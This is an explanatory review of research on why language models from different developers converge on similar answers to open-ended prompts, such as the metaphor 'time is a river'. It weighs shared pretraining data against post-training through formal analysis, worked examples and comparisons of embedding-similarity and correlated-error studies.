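# Whether similar outputs from different developers' language models come from shared pretraining data or from post-training

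## What is being explained, and the two explanations

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and a few dozen other organizations build their own, and most keep the details private. Even so, their models often give much the same answer to open-ended requests, which have many equally good answers.

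A request for a metaphor about time has become the standard example of similar outputs across models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave this request to 25 models, 50 times each, and the largest group of answers compared time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried it on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The request doesn't call for a river. A few answers compared time to a pickpocket or a glacier, which are also valid metaphors.

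People make the river comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to Heraclitus and point out that models which mostly answer "river" may have collapsed onto one idea or may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. This report therefore defines cross-developer convergence as models from different developers giving more similar outputs to the same prompt than a stated baseline. The baseline, or null, is the similarity expected if the models were not converging.

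Researchers tend to propose shared pretraining data and similar post-training together as causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made strongly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that the models share much of their web training data and that training on human feedback may have given them similar habits. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how models judge legal questions, likewise mentions both shared web text and overlapping fine-tuning. Both causes may contribute, but they arise at different stages of training, so what a developer would have to change to get more varied answers depends on which matters more.

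### How a chat model is made

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* only outlines the stages: preparing data, pre-training and post-training. The Olmo 3 family of models, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a better guide because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published the data and intermediate models for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text, which for Olmo 3 is about 5.9 trillion tokens long. Web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of Olmo 3's text. Academic PDFs add 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, and the rest includes mathematical web pages and Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues describe these as largely the same types of sources that other open projects use. Closed developers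 also use Common Crawl. OpenAI lists it in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, and Anthropic lists it for Claude Opus 5 in its *Training Data Summary* (2026).

Developers that start from the same archive can still train on different data. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. Another developer could keep many of the same pages if it filtered in much the same way, or quite different pages if it didn't.

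Mid-training is a late, shorter stage of base-model training that uses selected text. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining amount, including a lot of synthetic text (text that other models wrote) on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Much of this material comes from datasets that any developer can download. It also includes some instruction data, so even a base model has been trained on assistant-like text.

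These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", it may write a metaphor or another question, as if continuing a homework sheet. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, called an aligned model.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from instructions paired with answers. Olmo 3, from a Seattle nonprofit, comes in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists the SFT data for each. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The direct version learned from about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including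 OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 therefore learned to answer partly from competitors' models, and any other developer could use the same models or download the finished dataset. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a downloaded Olmo 3 SFT dataset in its own experiments. More than 300,000 of that dataset's 2.1 million examples come from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with OpenAI's models.

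The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model towards answers that people or other models preferred. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which was used for Olmo 3, each training item is a pair of answers to one prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The direct version of Olmo 3 had about 260,000 such pairs, and a GPT model judged some of them. Developers who share no data can still end up with similar training signals at this stage, because their raters may prefer similar answers.

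Many developers finish with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (for example, whether a number is correct or code passes its tests), and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Developers can reuse one another's published problems, and the correct answer to a problem is the same for every developer. Why RLVR would affect a metaphor about time is less obvious, but Ettinger and colleagues also included general chat prompts in this stage, and training on one kind of task can change behavior on another.

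### Repeating oneself and resembling others

Within-model similarity is how alike one model's repeated answers to the same prompt are, and between-model similarity is how alike two different models' answers to the same prompt are. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute over causes depends on distinguishing them.

Two language models can each give nearly the same answer every time and still differ from each other. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, prompted base models for metaphors about time by starting the text in the style of a helpful assistant. With that prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its responses, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%.

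Now suppose models C and D each pick at random from the same ten comparisons, all equally likely. Two answers from C match one time in ten, and so do an answer from C and an answer from D. Each model's answers vary, but nobody could tell which model wrote a given answer.

If further training made both C and D always answer with the river, their answers would match every time, within each model and between them. If it made C always answer with the river and D always answer with the thief, each model would be just as repetitive, but their answers would never match each other. Karouzos and colleagues measured how post-training makes models in the Olmo 3 family repeat themselves. To attribute similarity between developers' models to post-training, one also has to show that those models narrow onto the same answer.

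Two models can match each other often only if each one also repeats itself often, although repetitive models need not match. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. The chance that their answers match is the sum of the products *pq*, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cannot exceed the geometric mean of the models' own rates of repetition. If the models match 80% of the time, that mean must be at least 80%. Any explanation of frequent exact agreement therefore has to account for why each model repeats itself as well as why the models favor the same answer.

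### Three claims that could be false

The pretraining explanation is that base models from different developers already favor the same answers because they learned from much the same text. On this view, post-training makes the agreement visible by getting the models to answer at all, but adds little to that agreement. Fortier and colleagues come close to this position, arguing that models learn the sameness in pretraining and that alignment has only "revealed or magnified" it. This explanation is false if base models from different developers, suitably prompted, agree no more than the baseline.

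"Much the same text" can mean the same documents or the same sort of writing. If two developers divided the English-language web so that no page went to both, each half would still contain many comparisons of time to a river. Their models might still produce similar outputs because of the habits of people who write in English.

According to the post-training explanation, base models from different developers are no more alike than the baseline, and post-training makes them more similar. This could happen because developers use common materials, such as a public instruction dataset or the same teacher model, or because they have common aims and all reward the same helpful, polished, inoffensive manner. The explanation fails if the answer that aligned models share was already the most likely answer from their base models, or if models with unrelated post-training are just as similar.

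According to the mixed claim, pretraining sets which answers are likely, and post-training narrows models onto them. This narrowing is a form of sharpening, which means raising the probability of a model's already likely answers at the expense of its unlikely ones. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) illustrates this with requests for a random digit. A base model's choices depend heavily on the wording of the request. With one phrasing it gives mostly 7s, and with another it favors 1. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the wording hardly matters, and the model draws from a single distribution that closely matches one the base model already produced under some phrasing. Preference optimization then makes that distribution's most likely digits even more likely. Samanta and colleagues also found that a distribution from one family's base model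 could predict the distribution a different family would settle on. Without a result like this, the mixed claim would explain why each model repeats itself but not why different developers' models give similar answers.

Annotators' preferences are a plausible reason for preference optimization to work this way. According to research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), human annotators tend to prefer answers to which base models already assign high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. If so, annotators at rival companies would reward the same conventional answers without coordinating. But fine-tuning does not always narrow outputs, since experiments in the same paper show that SFT can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

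*The Oracle's Fingerprint* adds another possible explanation, that all these models have similar architectures. Architecture may affect how strongly a model favors its most likely answer, but it can't be the source of the river, which has to come from text at some stage of training.

The three claims part company over what one should find in the following cases.

| | Pretraining explanation | Post-training explanation | Mixed claim |
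|---|---|---|---|
| Base models from different developers | Agree nearly as much as their aligned versions, once a prompt gets them to answer | Agree no more than the baseline | Give varied answers, but rank the same few highest |
| Stage at which between-model similarity rises | Pretraining, with little change later | SFT or preference optimization | SFT or preference optimization, along with within-model similarity |
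| Same base model, different post-training data | Favored answer stays | Favored answer changes | Favored answer mostly stays; the degree of narrowing changes |
| Different pretraining text, same post-training | Favored answer changes | Favored answer stays | Favored answer changes |

Both the post-training explanation and the mixed claim predict a jump in similarity at SFT, so timing alone can't distinguish them. Separating them requires testing whether the base model's preferences predict the aligned model's answer. Researchers can do this without having the base model answer anything, by measuring the probabilities it assigns to a list of candidates. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) does this for categories such as trees and tools.

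The test with different post-training data needs some care, because enough fine-tuning on one odd answer can probably teach a model to give it. For real products, the question is whether the ordinary differences between companies' post-training data are large enough to change which answer a model favors.

### Why the question is hard

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the agreement open because the leading developers do not publish their training data. The summaries required by the EU's AI Act add only a little detail. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl but describes the other public datasets in general terms. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin found that the summary for the earlier GPT-5.5 does the same, and also lacks exact dates for the data collection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 refers to a "proprietary mix" of public web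 text, other datasets and synthetic data. Outsiders cannot use these documents to work out how many pages two companies' training data have in common.

Even less is known about post-training data. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 partly on material from users, human trainers and researchers, a description that could cover almost anything. Evidence about individual training stages therefore comes mostly from open models such as Olmo 3. Parikh acknowledges that applying this evidence to the leading commercial models is reasoning by analogy.

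Cost also makes the evidence lopsided. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, at an estimated $2.75 million, with roughly 47 of those days spent on the base model. Fine-tuning can be very cheap by comparison. Fortier and colleagues used just under a thousand examples in each of their fine-tuning experiments. A university group can repeatedly test the effects of changing the post-training data. Very few can afford the experiment in the last row of the table, which requires pretraining two large models on different text and then giving both the same post-training.

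## The theory of how training could make separate models agree

For idealized models, the likely outcome of that experiment follows from some fairly simple mathematics. Take one prompt, such as the request for a metaphor about time, and sort the possible answers by what they compare time to. Let p_A(y) be the probability that model A gives answer y. The chance that models A and B match is then the sum of products from the previous section,

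M(A, B) = Σ p_A(y) · p_B(y),

and the chance that A gives the same answer twice is

M(A, A) = Σ p_A(y)².

These measure between-model and within-model similarity, and a line of algebra connects them:

M(A, B) = ½ [M(A, A) + M(B, B)] − ½ Σ (p_A(y) − p_B(y))².

The rate at which two models give the same output equals the average rate at which each repeats its own output, minus an amount that depends on how much the models differ. Training can therefore raise agreement by making each model more repetitive or by making the models more alike. It can also make them more repetitive but less alike, in which case agreement may fall.

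### Learning from the same text

Let q(y) be how often answer y follows the prompt in the training text. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p(y) over that text, which splits into two parts:

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

H(q), the entropy of the text, measures how varied the text is, and the model can't change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best a model can do is reproduce the frequencies in the text.

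Two developers who trained large enough models on the same text would therefore end up with nearly the same distribution, and their models would give matching answers about as often as each model repeats its own. This would happen often only if the text itself were repetitive. For the models to match 80% of the time, a single comparison would have to make up at least 80% of the answers in the text.

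RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows the same rule, with example answers in place of web text. Two companies that fine-tune on the same dataset pull their models towards the same target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows experimentally that the models' outputs may become more or less varied during fine-tuning, depending on where the models started.

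### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a different kind of target. People compare answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score, r(y). Training then raises the chat model's average score, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the SFT model that training started from. The quantity to maximize is

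Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define

p⋆(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p⋆(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the quantity to maximize into

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p⋆).

Only the KL term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p⋆, so p⋆ is the optimum. The reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), and Z rescales the result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the same formula but doesn't use a separate reward model.

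GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare two answers. Z cancels, leaving

log [p⋆(y₁)/p⋆(y₂)] = log [p_ref(y₁)/p_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

When β is small, tiny differences in reward produce large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. Each answer does keep some probability, but one with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never appear, so it won't make a model's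 metaphors more varied in practice.

The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 51% of people preferring one answer and 49% the other. With no penalty, the best-scoring model always gives the majority's answer. In the usual model of preferences, the odds of preferring one answer are the exponential of its reward advantage, so a 51–49 split is a reward gap of 0.04. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the split exactly, while β = 0.01 turns it into odds of about 55 to 1.

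Suppose that raters at two companies both prefer the river to the thief by 51 to 49, and that both reference models give the two equal probability. At β = 0.01, the finished models match 96% of the time. If one company's raters instead prefer the thief by 51 to 49, the models match 4% of the time. With a penalty this weak, whether the models agree depends on which option each group of raters prefers, even when the preference is slight.

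Xiao and colleagues worry more about the reference model. At β = 1, if the reference model favors the thief 99 to 1 and people are evenly split, the finished model still favors the thief 99 to 1. They call it "preference collapse" when a minority's preference all but disappears. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they drew pairs of answers to the same prompts and found that the reference model very often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer answer's probability is a product of more numbers below one. If so, the lopsidedness may have little to do with ideas such as rivers and thieves. Either way, a reference model's bias makes two developers' models more alike only if both reference models share it.

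Some researchers blame the form of the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes lost variety in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) partly to the direction in which developers usually compute the KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction changes the optimum, but that either optimum can be narrow or broad depending on β and the rewards. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with a related divergence does not remove the reference model's bias.

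### When raters like typical answers

So far the reward could favor anything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting remedy, argue that it tends to favor typical text. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Leaving out a noise term that cancels, their reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y),

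where r_true is how good the answer really is, log p_ref stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. In the optimum, exp(α log p_ref(y)/β) is just p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

p⋆(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on p_ref(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which sharpens the distribution. This should matter most for requests for metaphors, jokes and stories, because so many answers are about equally good.

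The main evidence for a positive α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65. In the fitted model, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful than the other rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when the gap in typicality goes from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

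This is decent evidence that raters prefer probable text, but correctness is only one part of quality. Clear writing is probably both more helpful and more probable, and if so, α includes some real merit. A second check, with five smaller base models and four preference datasets, is weaker. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure could be chance. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for one of the datasets, so that dataset is little evidence of what people prefer.

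The 0.57 estimate can't go directly into the formula for γ because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06, which has little effect, but with β = 0.001 it would be 6.7, which has a large one. The scale of the rewards matters as well, so nobody can calculate the amount of sharpening in a commercial model from these estimates.

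More preference data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward model that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would also capture their preference for typical text.

### Two models and four metaphors

Suppose a model can describe time as a river, a thief, a weaver or a fire, and that all four metaphors are equally good. Before preference training, model A gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and model B gives them 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The chance that both models choose the same one is 0.140 + 0.075 + 0.050 + 0.015 = 0.28.

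With γ = 3, A's probabilities become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, and B's become about 0.55, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.04, so the models match 43% of the time. With γ = 10, both models nearly always answer with the river, and they match 89% of the time. Agreement rises even though the two companies' preference training has only a tendency to sharpen in common.

If B's first two values are swapped, B gives the thief 0.35 and the river 0.25. This barely changes agreement before sharpening, and the models still match 27% of the time. With γ = 3, agreement rises slightly to 29%, because both models give their unlikely answers less often. With γ = 10, two answers from the same model match about 90% of the time, but agreement between the models falls to 8%, because A gives the river 95% of the time and B gives the thief 94% of the time.

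The final case has no sharpening, but A and the swapped B share a reward that multiplies the river's weight by ten. A then gives the river 87% of the time and B gives it 77% of the time, even though B originally gave the thief more often. Their outputs match 68% of the time.

| | A with itself | A with B (both favor the river) | A with swapped B (B favors the thief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30% | 28% | 27% |
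| Sharpening, γ = 3 | 49% | 43% | 29% |
| Sharpening, γ = 10 | 90% | 89% | 8% |
| Shared reward, river × 10 | 76% | 74% | 68% |

Strong sharpening makes models agree only if their most likely outputs already coincide, but a shared reward can make them agree even when those outputs differ. The reward advantage can be small. Multiplying the river's weight by ten takes an advantage of 2.3β, or 0.23 when β is 0.1. Making the river more likely than the thief in the swapped B takes only 0.34β.

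Typicality bias is a bit of both. The formula with γ measures typicality by each model's own reference probabilities, but raters use their own sense of what is typical, which may be much the same at every company. Suppose that raters at both companies find the four metaphors typical in exactly A's proportions. A's distribution then sharpens as before, but training multiplies the swapped B's probabilities by powers of A's instead of its own. With the same strengths of bias (α/β of 2 and 9), the two models now match 42% and 86% of the time, instead of 29% and 8%.

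The HelpSteer result fits this reading. One set of human ratings favored text that was typical under base models from two different developers, which would be surprising if very different text were typical under each model. The result also makes the two explanations harder to separate. Raters at every company could be rewarding the river metaphor because they grew up reading the same sort of English that the models learned from. Preference training would then cause the agreement, but the raters' preference would reflect a habit also found in pretraining text.

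### What the formulas leave out

The optimum is where training would end if it ran perfectly, but real training can end elsewhere. GX-Chen and colleagues' comparison of two answers implies that, at the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. RLVR often gives every correct answer the same reward. Yet when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either a 1 or a 2, with a reward of 1.0 for both, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the digits, usually the 1, which the base model already favored. This is probably because an answer the model gives more often also gets more reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, with the KL penalty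 only counteracting it. Real training may therefore sharpen more than the optimum would.

Some developers also drop the KL penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has none. RLHF Book notes that the optimum p⋆ applies only when the penalty is part of training. Without it, any distribution over the top-scoring answers is equally good, and which one the model reaches depends on its starting point and the details of training.

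There is also a gap between ideas and wordings, because sharpening acts on the probabilities of exact token sequences. Suppose a model uses a river metaphor 40% of the time, in forty wordings at 1% each, and a thief metaphor 30% of the time, always in the same phrase. With γ = 3, the thief metaphor's weight is 0.3³ = 0.027, while the river metaphor's is 40 × 0.01³ = 0.00004. The thief metaphor becomes far more likely, despite starting out less common, because its probability is concentrated in one phrase. Sharpening could therefore make two base models that favor the same metaphor diverge, or make two that favor different metaphors converge on the same cliché.

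The formulas also treat each prompt separately, whereas one network answers all prompts, most of which never appear in the preference data. A tendency toward plain wording learned from rated summaries may or may not carry over to metaphors. The measured effects of DPO also don't settle how far these formulas explain agreement between different companies' models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO made the errors of agents running the same model more strongly correlated, but that is similarity within one model.

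The formulas start from p_ref, which usually already includes the effects of SFT. If two companies' reference models both favor the river, preference training sharpens that tendency in the same way whether the models learned it from web text or from example answers written by the same third model.

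## Measurements of released chat models from different developers

Outsiders cannot see the probabilities in these formulas for a closed model, but they can ask it for a metaphor for the same thing fifty times and compare the answers. Surveys of released chat models work roughly this way. They differ in what they ask for and how they score similarity, but most of the dispute is over the baseline.

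### A hundred open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues took prompts from WildChat and used GPT-4o to select those with many acceptable answers. They gave 100 human-checked prompts from this set to more than 70 models and report on 25 models in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Top-p was 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens, those making up roughly the last tenth of the probability at each step. The models would probably look slightly more varied without that cut.

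OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small then turned each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the highest scores were between models from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

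Some answers also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a range of slim iPhone cases. Two models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both were Alibaba models, so that match is not evidence of convergence between developers.

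Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possibilities. Their choice of prompts may also contribute a little, because WildChat includes replies from OpenAI's models, and developers such as the Olmo team use it for fine-tuning. A model trained on WildChat could have learned a GPT model's answer to one of the test prompts.

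### What counts as a high score

The one comparison Jiang and colleagues gave for their scores was a set of randomly paired answers, nearly all to different prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same prompt from any sensible writers, human or machine, would score higher. One of their examples pairs a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11 because they share no topic, vocabulary or format. A higher score for answers to the same prompt may therefore only mean that the models stayed on topic. In their current text, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

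Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline by comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Jiang and colleagues shared the answers, which came from 43 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. In one version, an algorithm grouped the answers to each of 50 prompts by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. In the other, Claude Fable 5 labeled answers to 15 prompts by their main idea, and pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70. The share of different-idea pairs scoring above 0.8 was 20% or 32%, depending on the version.

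That doesn't account for all of the similarity. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the excess is evidence of similarity within models rather than between them. The between-model averages are nearer the stricter baseline. The least similar pair of models averaged 0.71, about the same as two different ideas, and the most similar pair averaged about 0.1 higher.

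Even the stricter baseline is too low for judging convergence, because it contains only pairs with different ideas, and independent writers sometimes have the same idea. Models that had not converged at all would score somewhat above 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how often that happens.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas without using embeddings by having Claude Fable 5 record what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the 43 open-weight models, compared with 80.5% for the newer commercial models. Two randomly drawn answers from the newer models would both contain a river about 65% of the time (0.805 squared). Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster, centered on the image of a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the open-weight models' answers.

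Time is an extreme example of this agreement on one image. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, including love, food and the Internet, and answers about time were among the least varied. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 39% of answers.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much different models' answers overlap. They pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and found that the 50 most similar to one another came from about eight different models. That number would be one if the models were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would be about 22 if they were indistinguishable. The answers therefore overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable.

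### People as the baseline

Human answers to the same prompts would be an obvious baseline, but they are now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had more success with three standard creativity tests. The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses of an object such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett gave the tests to 22 models and 114 people, then excluded 12 of the people as possible bots. The main comparison uses seven models from seven developers. They embedded each whole response and measured the distance between responses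 as one minus the cosine similarity, so a lower number means the responses are more alike.

| Average distance between responses | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but the models' answers resembled each other more than the people's did.

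Format explains part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses in the first task, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size. But a gap of 0.15 remains on the Divergent Association Task, where every response is ten single words. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising $200 for the top score raised their distance on the first task only to 0.576. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

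One of their side results is hard to reconcile with either explanation. The average distance among five of Meta's Llama models was 0.441, not significantly different from the 0.445 between models from different companies. The Llama models presumably share far more training with each other than with Google's or Cohere's models, so they should be clearly more alike whichever stage matters. Perhaps whatever makes models similar is common to the whole industry, or perhaps embeddings of short lists are too coarse to detect greater similarity within a group of five models.

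The comparison with humans weakens the idea that models just reproduce common human habits. A model that had learned the exact frequencies in human writing would be about as varied as the writers, but these models were much less varied than the participants. This suggests that training or sampling narrowed their output somewhat. The evidence isn't conclusive, because web pages that list unusual uses for a fork may be more repetitive than the 102 participants' answers.

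Other researchers have extended the human comparison beyond creativity tests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, with 23 open-weight models and about three human answers per prompt. So few answers make the human figure for any one prompt noisy, but they don't bias the average. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures convergence on a scale set by human disagreement. It also points out that an earlier study compared the agreement between two different people with one model's consistency over two runs, when the fair comparison is with the agreement between two models.

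### Agreement on wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests allow models to be compared without judging whether two answers express the same idea. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, since agreement on correct answers is unsurprising. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three wrong options. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

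Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair.

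The best models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes. They may have learned the same falsehoods, or they may simply be missing the same flawed or misleading questions. Accurate models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so the questions they still miss may be mostly those with a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Similar web text is unlikely to explain this much agreement, so models sold under different names may not always be independent.

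Random choice is also a weak baseline because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examine how much such assumptions matter. Suppose two models each answer half of a test correctly. If they were independent on every question, one would expect both to be right or both to be wrong 50% of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 10% right. Independent models would then be right or wrong together 82% of the time, with the extra 32 points coming from the differences in question difficulty.

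Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for tempting wrong options. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The models may still have converged. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. The difficulty estimates also come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models looked independent, because a question that all of them missed counted as hard. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared once the data included other companies' models. If every available model had converged, this method would misclassify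 the convergence as difficulty. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models, the pattern that remained after adjusting for difficulty matched who had built the models and how, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the monoculture there is real.

The same choice of baseline arises with metaphors. A baseline could allow each prompt its own popular answers, much as a test has its own easy questions. Two models that each give the river 80% of the time would then count as independent, because both draw from the same popular answers. That baseline can't help identify the cause of the agreement, because it takes for granted that the models share these popular answers, which is what needs explaining. A baseline for this purpose should not adjust for anything that training could have produced.

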